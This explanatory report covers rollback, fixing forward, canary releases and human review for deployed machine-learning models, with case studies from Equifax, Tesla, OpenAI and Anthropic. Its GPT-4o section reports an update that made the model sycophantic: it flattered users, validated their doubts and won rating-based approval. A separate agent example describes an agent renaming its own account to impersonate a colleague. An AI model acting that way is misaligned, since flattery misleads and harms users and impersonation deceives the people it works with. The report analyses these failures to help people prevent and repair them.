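# Rollback and human approval as remedies for failures of deployed machine-learning models

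## Deployed models, their failures and two remedies

A machine-learning model is a program that works out its answers from patterns in past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It becomes a deployed model when people begin to use those answers on real customers, data or systems. Its errors can then do harm, as when a lender turns away a borrower who would have repaid or a hospital misses a bleed on a scan. Organisations mostly use one of two remedies. They return to an earlier version of the model, which engineers call rollback, or they have a person approve what the model proposes before anyone acts on it. Rollback helps only if the earlier version was sound, and human approval helps only if the approver notices the errors.

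### A model that scores loan applications

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its analysts gather several years of past loans and record what the lender knew about each borrower at the time (income, debts, missed payments) and how the loan ended. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new application, the trained model produces a probability of default, say 6%. Lenders cannot observe creditworthiness, so they train the model on defaults as a stand-in. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that the reliability of this stand-in may change over time.

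Before release, the analysts test the model on loans held back from training. US bank supervisors call the fuller form of this check "validation". Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is advisory and does not cover generative AI, validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need requires earlier use, the guidance suggests limiting that use or monitoring the model more closely. In daily use, the model scores each application and a rule turns the score into a decision. The lender approves applications that score under 5%, declines those over 15% and passes the rest to a loan officer.

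Much of what decides an application lies in the serving system, which is everything around the model that shapes its output. It includes the feeds that fetch credit records, the code that turns those records into inputs such as "months since the last missed payment", the cut-offs, the routing that sends each application to a particular version of the model, and the software that runs the model. For a chatbot, it also includes the prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes. A fault in any of these can cause a wrong decision even if the model hasn't changed since it was trained.

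Equifax, a US credit bureau, had such a fault in 2022. The US consumer finance regulator found in a consent order (CFPB, 2025) that a code change in the company's scoring server on 17 March had made some scoring models count time from a fixed date instead of the current date. The models therefore received wrong inputs and produced wrong scores. More than 600,000 people had scores that were at least 10 points too low, and thousands may have received worse credit offers as a result.

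Faults outside the model are common in newer systems too. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in Microsoft's language-model services. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it. Another 20% began in the infrastructure, 16% in the model's configuration, and 4% in operations such as alerting and rollout.

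### Regression, latent defect and drift

A regression is a fault that an update introduces. The term comes from the software industry, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains. In the loan example, engineers rewrite the code that counts months since the last missed payment, and the new code counts from a fixed day in the past. Applicants who settled their arrears long ago now look like recent defaulters, although the previous version scored them correctly. Equifax's fault was a regression of this sort.

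Few updates are worse for everybody. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies negative flips, which are answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Its negative flip rate is the probability that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right. Suppose the lender's old model judged 850 of 1,000 applications correctly and the new one judges 880 correctly. The gain of 30 could come from fixing 60 cases and breaking 30 others, which would be a negative flip rate of 30/850, or about 3.5%. Rolling back would then correct the 30 broken cases but undo the 60 fixes.

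Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive small language models with public weights. In each pair, the newer model's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher. On one set of programming problems, however, each newer model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older one had solved.

A latent defect is present from the start but noticed only later. The lender's past loans include few people who live on gig work, so the model scores irregular income as a risk. Every version trained on those records has the same flaw. It can stay hidden for years because, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), outcomes in credit scoring arrive 12 to 36 months late. Some never arrive, because an applicant whom the lender declines has no chance to repay and prove the score wrong.

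Drift is a change in the world, or in the incoming data, that makes an unchanged model perform worse. For example, when interest rates rise, households that used to manage their instalments can fall behind. In the public records of Lending Club, an American loan platform, the default rate ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the year. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes changes in the make-up of the applicants from changes in the default rate in such data.

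Drift can also go undetected by the usual test of a credit model, which measures how well the model ranks applicants by risk. Suppose the model gives one applicant a 4% risk of default and another 8%, and a recession doubles both true risks. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so its test result doesn't change, but the lender is now pricing an 8% risk as if it were 4%. Borrowers sometimes cause the drift themselves. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank described how customers who understood that busy accounts earned higher limits could manipulate the score. One large bank in the study updated its behavioural models every month.

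### Going back, repairing and doing without

Rollback means replacing the current version of the model, or of any part of the serving system, with an earlier one. The article *Canary Release* describes the simplest case, in which the old version is still running and engineers reroute users to it until they have fixed the problem. The lender could restore last month's model, or keep the current model and restore last month's date code.

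Fixing forward means repairing a fault with a new change. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, describes what happens when a release can't be rolled back. Engineers have to find the defect, patch it and deploy the patch while users are still getting errors, which almost certainly prolongs the harm. At Microsoft, engineers dealt with 44 of the 156 incidents by hotfix, a hand-made change to code or configuration. Those incidents took the longest to bring under control, largely because each change needed checking. Lenders, though, mostly have to fix forward when a model drifts. For a model that no longer performs as expected, the Federal Reserve's guidance suggests overlays (corrections that staff apply on top of a model's output), adjustment or redevelopment, but does not list returning to an older model.

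A fallback is the process that replaces the model when no version of it is fit for use. The lender might apply a simple limit on debt relative to income, or send every application to its loan officers, though they would soon have a backlog.

Operators can limit the damage of a bad update before they need any of this. In a canary release, they give the update to a small share of traffic and compare the results with the rest. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The method depends on faults showing quickly. A canary at the lender would expose a crash within minutes and a sudden fall in average scores within a day or so. It would take a year or more to show whether the new model picks worse borrowers, because their loans would still be running.

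### Approval, monitoring and release

Under human-in-the-loop approval, a model's output takes effect only after a person, called the reviewer, accepts it. The loan officer who receives the middle band of applications is a reviewer. A reviewer's decision that differs from the model's output is called an override, whether or not the reviewer was right.

"Human oversight" is a wider term. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people both monitor and intervene. They distinguish real-time oversight, where someone can stop or change a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone watches results in bulk over days or weeks and may have the system retrained. The loan officer does real-time oversight. An analyst who charts the average score each morning does systemic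 oversight, without approving anything. Approving the release of a new version differs from both, in that the approver sees test results and no applicant is waiting.

These people see different faults, as the Equifax error shows. A loan officer looking at one file sees a score that is 10 points too low but looks like any other score. The analyst's chart might show a step on 17 March. A release approver who had run the old and new code on the same thousand applications could have caught the error before it reached anyone. Equifax's settlement with Pennsylvania, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), emphasizes this last check. The company, which denies any wrongdoing, agreed to deploy changes likely to lower consumers' scores only after a review of how staff had developed and tested them.

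The two remedies also act at different times, with approval coming before an output takes effect and rollback coming after someone has noticed a fault in outputs already released. Equifax introduced the error on 17 March, began to investigate on 22 March, fixed part of it on 6 April and fixed the rest on 8 April. Even an instant rollback on 22 March would have come after five days of wrong scores and would not have recalled any of them. Under the settlement, Equifax continued to reimburse affected lenders for claims it received up to the end of 2024.

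### Automation bias

A reviewer who accepts nearly every output may be doing the job well, if the model is nearly always right. Accepting an output because the model produced it is a problem. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases against contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, as when a loan officer declines a sound applicant because of a "high risk" label. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system raised no alarm, as when the officer passes a forged payslip because no fraud warning appeared.

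Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the reviewer never consults contrary evidence that was available, while in the strong form the reviewer knows the evidence and follows the system anyway. Their example of the strong form is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but isn't very confident. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right. Putting the applicant's bank statements on the same screen as the score might help an officer who never opened them, but it probably wouldn't help this one, who has already weighed the case.

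Trusting the system in this way may be good sense rather than bias, since someone unsure of their own judgement may do well to rely on a system with a better record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how reliable the system is in the case at hand, regardless of how confident the person feels, and that the officer had a specific reason to doubt it. This reply works for the officer but is harder to apply to the experiment they cite as a close match, in which Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Across 560 estimates with AI help, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's 67 times, wrongly in 38 cases and rightly in 29. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the experimenters did not control for how sure the experts had been, so some of the 38 may have been reasonable decisions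 that turned out wrong.

Some failures of review resemble automation bias but have other causes. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors by people whose workload leaves no time to check, or deference that comes from institutional pressure, as automation bias. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Because such people already doubt the tools, training them to be more sceptical would change little.

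### What the evidence can show

Some claims about rollback and approval can be settled by reasoning, without a trial. If every earlier version has the gig-worker defect, rolling back will not remove it. Reasoning alone cannot establish how often operators face that situation, and the accuracy of any numbers it produces depends on its assumptions. Google, for example, calls its own canary calculation a very simple model and notes that it assumes an even load.

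Incident reports describe real faults with dates and causes, but only those that somebody noticed and thought worth writing up. Ranganathan and colleagues counted only high-severity incidents, and they classified an incident with several causes by the first one in the summary. All 156 incidents had a web server error code, meaning that a request had failed or timed out. A model that promptly returned a wrong answer was therefore unlikely to be counted. Reports from legal disputes have a different weakness, because one side wrote the findings and the other may contest them.

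In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and can plant wrong ones, so they can measure the catch rate, which is the share of a model's wrong outputs that reviewers reject or correct. With a comparison group, they can also measure what the model's advice changed. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Wrong advice from the software led to more errors than no advice. Experiments are artificial, though. In this one no patient was at risk, and students in a study may not behave like doctors at the end of a shift.

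Workplace records show how long reviewers such as doctors and loan officers spend on cases under a real workload, and how often they override the model. The records usually don't include the right answer for each case. A lender could therefore see an override rate of 2% either because the model is excellent and the officers are careful, or because the model is poor and the officers click "accept" without checking.

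Surveys can provide information about motives and policies that logs don't contain, as the Canadian survey did. But they depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. For example, a manager may report that a person reviews every decision without ever having seen this happen.

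## When a return to an earlier version can work

Rollback changes which version produces the next output and leaves everything else as it was. Its main attraction is that it needs no diagnosis. An engineer who knows only that errors began after Tuesday's release can restore Monday's version and look for the cause later. This repairs the failure if five conditions hold:

1. The fault came in with a change.
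2. The earlier version still exists and works with today's data, software and users.
3. Someone notices the fault while most of the harm is still ahead.
4. The operator can separately undo what the faulty version did, or compensate for it.
5. The earlier version has no worse known fault.

Rolling back an update won't fix a fault that the earlier version already had. Timing alone is weak evidence that the update caused the fault. For example, a lender may release a new model in the month that interest rates rise, then blame it for defaults that the old model would also have missed. Running the old model on the same recent applications is a better test. If the two models give similar scores, the update is probably not the cause.

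The old version must also be able to run on today's inputs, and it must be better overall than the new one. Suppose the release that broke the lender's date code also closed a loophole that had let applicants overstate their income. Rolling back would fix the dates but reopen the loophole. One advantage of the old version is that months of use have already exposed many of its faults.

The origin of the fault and the state of the old version determine whether a rollback will improve the next decision. The operator can prevent or repair more of the total harm if they notice the fault early and have a way to undo past outputs.

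### What each day of delay costs

Suppose a model makes 1 million decisions a day and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 5%. Staff take three days to notice and one more to restore the old version. The number of extra errors is

decisions per day × share of traffic exposed × rise in error rate × days until recovery

or 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.03 × 4 = 120,000. Small changes to the story alter the result a good deal.

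| Change to the example | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| None | 120,000 |
| Restoring the old version takes no time | 90,000 |
| Staff notice after one day instead of three | 60,000 |
| A canary release holds exposure at 5% for all four days | 6,000 |
| The canary lasts one day, then everyone gets the update | 91,500 |

Even an instant rollback prevents only a quarter of the extra errors, because the rest happen before anyone notices. The canary prevents 95% of them, but only if the operator compares the two groups of traffic and waits for evidence before widening the release. While the canary runs, 95% of traffic has a 2% error rate and 5% has a 5% error rate, so the overall rate is 2.15%. Someone watching only the total could easily mistake the rise from 2% for noise.

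The formula weights every error equally and assumes a steady flow. Some systems do most of their damage before any person could react. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), engineers at Google, mention in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes. For systems that bid on items or filter mail, they suggest limiting the number of actions and sending an automatic alert when the system reaches the limit, which should be broad enough not to trigger by accident. Such a limit caps the loss without anyone having to establish that the model is wrong.

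### Why small regressions last

To find out whether an update has made a model worse, the operator needs labelled cases, meaning cases for which someone has established the right answer. Suppose it labels separate random samples from the old and new versions. The usual approximation for the number needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that two equally good versions would trigger a false alarm in one comparison out of 20. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test would miss a real difference of this size one time in five.

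Telling a 2% error rate from a 5% one takes about 590 labelled cases per version, while telling 2% from 2.1% takes about 315,000, or about 540 times as many. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the rates, so a difference 30 times smaller would alone require 900 times as many. The actual increase is smaller because lower error rates vary less from sample to sample.

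If staff can label 200 outputs from each version a day, they will find the large regression in three days, but the small one would take them more than four years. The small regression adds 1,000 errors a day, so after four months it has added as many errors as the large one did in four days. Heavy traffic doesn't speed up detection, because the limit is how many outputs staff can label.

Running both versions on the same inputs greatly reduces the number of cases that staff must label to compare them. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, do this in a simulated system that decides whether to keep a newly trained model. At the last step they count only the cases in which exactly one version is right, since the others don't show which is better. Suppose an update breaks 0.3% of cases and fixes 0.2%, so that the error rate again rises from 2% to 2.1%. By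 the same kind of calculation, the operator would have to run about 39,000 cases through both versions. On a yes-or-no question, staff would need to label only the roughly 200 cases on which the two disagreed. However, the operator has to keep the old version running for this, and an offline comparison leaves out how users respond to the new outputs. It also can't show whether a loan that was never made would have been repaid.

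Some operators automate rollback, which requires a threshold. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a rule that restored the previous version of robot software whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. Each of four runs contained three planted regressions. The rule caught all three in three of the runs and none in the fourth, where the drops never reached 15%. Testing each version before release stopped all twelve. A lower threshold might have caught the missed regressions, but if set too low it would also reverse sound updates because of ordinary variation.

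### Why a model is hard to restore alone

A model shares databases, caches and other models with the rest of the organisation, and these keep changing after an update. If the lender's new version stores risk grades as letters instead of numbers, the old code can't read any record written since the release after a rollback. The faulty version might also save a wrong value in a cache, which stores recent results so that they don't have to be recalculated. The restored version would then read that value and repeat the error until someone clears the cache.

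Search systems have a similar problem. A retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model to use, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and looks for close matches. Embeddings from separately trained versions are generally not comparable. If engineers rebuilt the index of stored embeddings with the new retriever and deleted the old index, they must recompute the old index before they can go back. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who trained new embedding models to stay comparable with old ones so that the stored collection did not need recomputing.

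Models also become dependent on each other. Sculley and colleagues describe "correction cascades", in which one model takes another's output and learns a small adjustment to it. A lender might feed its credit score into a fraud model. If staff retrain the fraud model on scores from a new credit model and then restore the old credit model, the fraud model receives scores unlike those it was trained on. Even correcting a badly calibrated input can make a model worse if the model has learned to allow for the error.

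Operators do not always know what depends on a model. Another team may have been reading its scores from a log file without telling anyone, which Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumption. A cut-off set by hand for one version may also be wrong for the next. The lender should therefore restore the model together with its cut-offs, input code and dependent models, which it can do only if it recorded which versions ran together. Keeping frozen copies of inputs makes this easier, though the copies go stale and cost money to maintain.

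The faulty version may also have affected the data used to train later versions. If a lender's model declined many creditworthy applicants, restoring the old model does not supply their missing repayment records, so the next model will be trained on loans that the faulty one selected. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a model's choices, or keeping part of the data free of its influence. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applications it would normally decline, and accept the losses.

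Automatic retraining can bring back a fault that a rollback has just removed. If a damaged data feed caused the problem, the next scheduled run will train on the same damaged records. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore block retraining after such a rollback until 200 consecutive records pass the quality checks or a time limit runs out. Release software needs a similar block. tianpan.co's *Model Rollback Velocity*, a 2026 blog post about running language models, warns that a deployment pipeline may treat a rollback as just another release and resume the faulty rollout an hour later.

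Many organisations rent a language model hosted by a provider and call it by name. The provider may switch that name to a newer version, so the model changes even though the customer's code does not. According to a post on tianpan.co, staff can then spend the start of an incident ruling out their own changes, and restoring the old setting may not bring back the old model because the same name may now refer to the new one. The post's remedy is to use dated version names and record the previous one at each upgrade. This works for as long as the provider keeps offering the old version.

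Even when the old version is available, it may not be ready for full traffic. Operators often reassign its machines once most users have moved to the new version. Providers also discount prompts whose opening text they have recently processed and stored, but each model version has its own store. By the time of a rollback, much of the old version's store may have expired, so requests are slower and cost more. A post on tianpan.co therefore recommends moving traffic back in stages, which leaves some users on the faulty version for longer. The alternative is to pay for idle capacity during every rollout. The post gives no measurements of how much time the idle capacity saves.

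### What the faulty version has already done

Restoring an earlier model doesn't recall letters or reverse payments that have already gone out. To correct past decisions, the lender has to know which version made each one, rerun those applications with the sound version, and contact the people whose result changes. If it didn't record the version and the inputs, it can't identify those people. Some harms, such as losing a house purchase because the loan came too late, can only be compensated.

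Failures of AI agents are harder to fix by rollback. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a payment service. When an agent fails, its operator can return its working memory to an earlier checkpoint while leaving the model unchanged. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs from public collections. According to its analysis, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

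In one example from the paper, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Returning the agent to its state before the mistake would leave the account renamed. Wang and colleagues also warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key, so that the receiving service can recognise a duplicate. But an agent writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old key.

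The count of 35 depends on one language model's reading of each run, and most of the tasks were research questions with few outside effects. It is therefore weak evidence of how often agents that handle money leave damage that a checkpoint can't reverse. An operator who wants protection against such damage has to build it separately, for example by keeping a log of completed actions that the agent must check before it acts again.

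### Better models that fail on old cases

An update can cause negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, even when the design and data stay the same. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one model with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of images and correct errors on as many. An operator who wants to roll back but has lost the old model file therefore can't recover it by training again on the same data, because the resulting model may be just as accurate but will make different mistakes.

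Language models show the same pattern. When Sheng and Lu compared pairs of small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the newer version in each pair missed 25% to 29% of the questions that the older one had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 scored just 0.6 points lower than Llama 3 overall, but it missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Some of these losses are due to luck, because the older models answered only 28% to 42% of the questions correctly and must have guessed some of those answers. On school mathematics, where Qwen2.5 was already strong, its successor missed 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, or 2.6%. These percentages may not hold for today's leading models, which are far larger, but an operator can measure the rate for its own model by running both versions on a few hundred familiar cases.

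When a new version gets cases wrong that the earlier one got right, the errors matter more if people have learned where the model is reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. A new version raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

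In an online game that tested the idea, paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Over the first 75 rounds, they learned which kinds of object the program got wrong, such as blue squares. An update then raised the program's accuracy to 85%.

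The workers' results improved when the update only removed errors. When it introduced errors on other objects, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn the pattern again. The game was simple and showed the result after every round. A loan officer who waits a year or more to see whether a borrower repays would presumably take much longer to adjust.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In one comparison on credit-risk data, the newer model was better at ranking borrowers but had a compatibility score of 0.66, meaning it got about a third of the older model's correct cases wrong. The older model was trained on 200 examples and the newer on 5,000, a bigger jump than in most real updates.

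A rollback in the first week restores behaviour that users still know, so it is more likely to work than one six months later. By then, users such as loan officers may have learned the new model's weak points, and other software may have adapted to its outputs. For them, going back would be a second incompatible update, even if the old model file is intact.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with a heavier penalty where the old one had been right. In a test on ImageNet, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images while raising the error rate only from 30.3% to 30.5%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, a more recent paper on image classifiers, describes a method that aims to preserve the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the others,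 because a small margin makes a flip more likely.

An operator can also keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to have flipped. Using signals that compared the two versions, they repaired 27% to 31% of the flips in three tests, but lost some answers that only the new model had right. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator choosing them in advance might do worse. Splitting the traffic makes more sense when the broken cases share a visible feature. If the update fails only on joint applications, the lender can send those to the old model and keep the new one for everyone else.

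### When another remedy is better

The five conditions sort the common sources of failure as follows.

| Source of failure | Condition most at risk | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to the model or serving system | Old version still works with today's data and software | Roll back, then correct past decisions |
| Update that fixes more than it breaks | Earlier version has no worse fault | Repair the update, or send the affected cases to the old version |
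| Latent defect | Fault came in with a change | Fix forward, and use a fallback for the affected cases |
| Drift | Fault came in with a change | Retrain or adjust, with a fallback if errors are serious |
| Damaged data feed | Old version still works with today's data | Repair the feed and stop retraining until it is clean |
| Provider changes a hosted model | Old version still exists | Return to a dated version, or move to another tested model |

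Drift and damaged data are easy to confuse because both can raise an unchanged model's error rate. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish them by whether the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. If borrowers with the same income become more likely to default, it has changed, and the model needs to learn the new relation. The relation stays the same when a feed starts reporting income in the wrong currency, so retraining on that data would teach the model a false one. Returning to an older model helps with damaged data only if a newer model has already learned from the damaged records, and the older model still needs a working feed.

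Their simulations also show that caution can worsen results under drift. They used 13 streams of data to test a system that retrained models, tried each new one in a canary and rolled back failures. When the scoring counted one retraining as equal to one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the rollback, improved the net result on 11 of the 13 streams. In a related comparison, canaries rejected many new models that would have been worth having. When one retraining counted as much as hundreds of errors, the full system did better than three simpler policies on some streams. The higher figure is probably more realistic for a bank, where each new model needs validation. The scoring also weights all errors equally, so it gives no extra credit for preventing a rare disaster, which is a major reason to use a canary.

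*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback in robot systems after an upgrade ran into conditions such as sensor noise or slow motors. Rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts, but afterwards the robots regained only part of their earlier success at tasks. A partial recovery makes sense if the noise is still there when the old version returns.

Fixing forward is better when the old version no longer suits current conditions, or when the cause is known and the repair is small enough to test quickly. Equifax's date error might look like such a case, since the earlier code already contained the correct formula. Copying that formula into the new release would be fixing forward, and it would keep any other improvements. Users stay exposed to the fault until the fix is deployed, unless engineers can switch off the affected part.

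Switching the model off suits features that are optional and actions that nobody can reverse. A shop can do without product recommendations for a day. If an agent has begun sending wrong payments, its operators should stop it until they know which payments went out, even if a sound earlier version exists.

Where the decisions can't wait, the operator needs a fallback, and the fallback's error rate matters as much as the model's. Suppose a simple rule would be wrong on 4% of the million daily decisions. If the faulty model is wrong on 5%, switching to the rule prevents 10,000 errors a day. If the model is wrong on 3%, the rule adds 10,000 errors a day, and it is better to leave the model running while engineers repair it, unless the model's errors are much more harmful than the rule's. The operator can make that choice quickly only if it has measured the rule's error rate beforehand.

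## Published accounts of rollbacks

Tesla, OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of eight faults that they introduced into systems already in use. The dates show roughly how long the companies took to find each fault and how long they took to reverse it, which is the only part that better rollback tools can shorten.

### Tesla's driving software, October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to the cars of customers testing its "Full Self-Driving" features. The next morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings, and some cars braked by themselves. Drivers called the update "terrifying" and "almost undrivable", according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*.

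Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, traced the fault to two computer chips in each car. When a car woke from a parked mode in which one chip sleeps, the chips could lose contact. This fault in the serving system made the neural networks that interpret the cameras' video run irregularly. The networks could then give nearby vehicles a negative speed, which set off the warnings and the brakes.

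Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a corrected version. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and switched the safety features back on as cars installed it. The rollback was thus a temporary measure until a new version could provide a lasting repair. By Friday, all but 17 of 11,704 cars had the corrected version or a later one. When Tesla amended the notice in December, it raised the number of cars to 11,728 and reported that all of them had the repair.

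This fault was easy to find because drivers couldn't overlook a warning chime and sudden braking, only cars with the new version had the problem, and engineers could trigger it on demand. The stopgap left some cars without emergency braking until the corrected version arrived. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but fewer than 12,000 cars over a day or two are too few to show that switching the feature off was safe.

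### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, was harder to judge because many users liked the faulty version. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

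The fault arose in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The new version added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

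Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model offline, and the results generally looked good. It also compared the new version with the old one in an A/B test, and the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

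OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured users' approval, which the model had learned to win. A larger test group would only have made the misleading result more precise.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

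The stopgap prompt was quicker than the rollback because it left the new model in place and changed only its instructions. OpenAI wrote that the prompt was meant to mitigate much of the harm, but it did not publish any measurement of how much the prompt reduced the flattery. Restoring the previous model was safer because its faults were already known.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude, 2025

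Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers in August 2025, and the company took weeks to find the causes. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it later published, describes three faults in the software and machines that run the models. The faults overlapped in time and affected different users.

From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests to its Sonnet 4 model, at first about 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing rules rather than rolling back. It began deploying the correction on 4 September. By 16 September, the rollout was complete on its own service and Google's cloud but still under way on Amazon's.

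On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began making the models occasionally choose very unlikely words, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an Anthropic notice that appears to concern this fault. Anthropic said in the notice that the trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and that it was still rolling back the change for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 had the fault until 2 September.

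To write each word, a language model gives every candidate a probability and draws from the most likely ones. Engineers had noticed the third fault as early as December 2024, when they found that the most likely candidate sometimes disappeared. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different candidates first. For example, probabilities of 0.3004 and 0.3001 round to the same value in the 16-bit format but remain different in the 32-bit one. The engineers added a workaround.

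In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates return completely wrong results. The errors could depend on what the chip had calculated just before, or on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

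Anthropic rolled back the rewrite for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers couldn't reproduce the bug there. Rollback normally can't help with a latent defect, because the earlier version contains it too, but here the earlier version also contained code that happened to hide it. To stop relying on that code, Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and began working with the compiler's developers on a repair.

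### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic normally tests a change on benchmarks and gives it to a small canary group first. Its evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result of a programming task will miss a wrong step if the task still ends well.

The faults were also rare. Suppose a model's normal error rate is 2% and every misrouted request gets a wrong answer, raising it to 2.8%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for small regressions, staff would need about 5,700 labelled answers from each version to detect the rise. If only one in ten misrouted requests gets a wrong answer, the rate rises to 2.08% and staff would need about 490,000 from each version.

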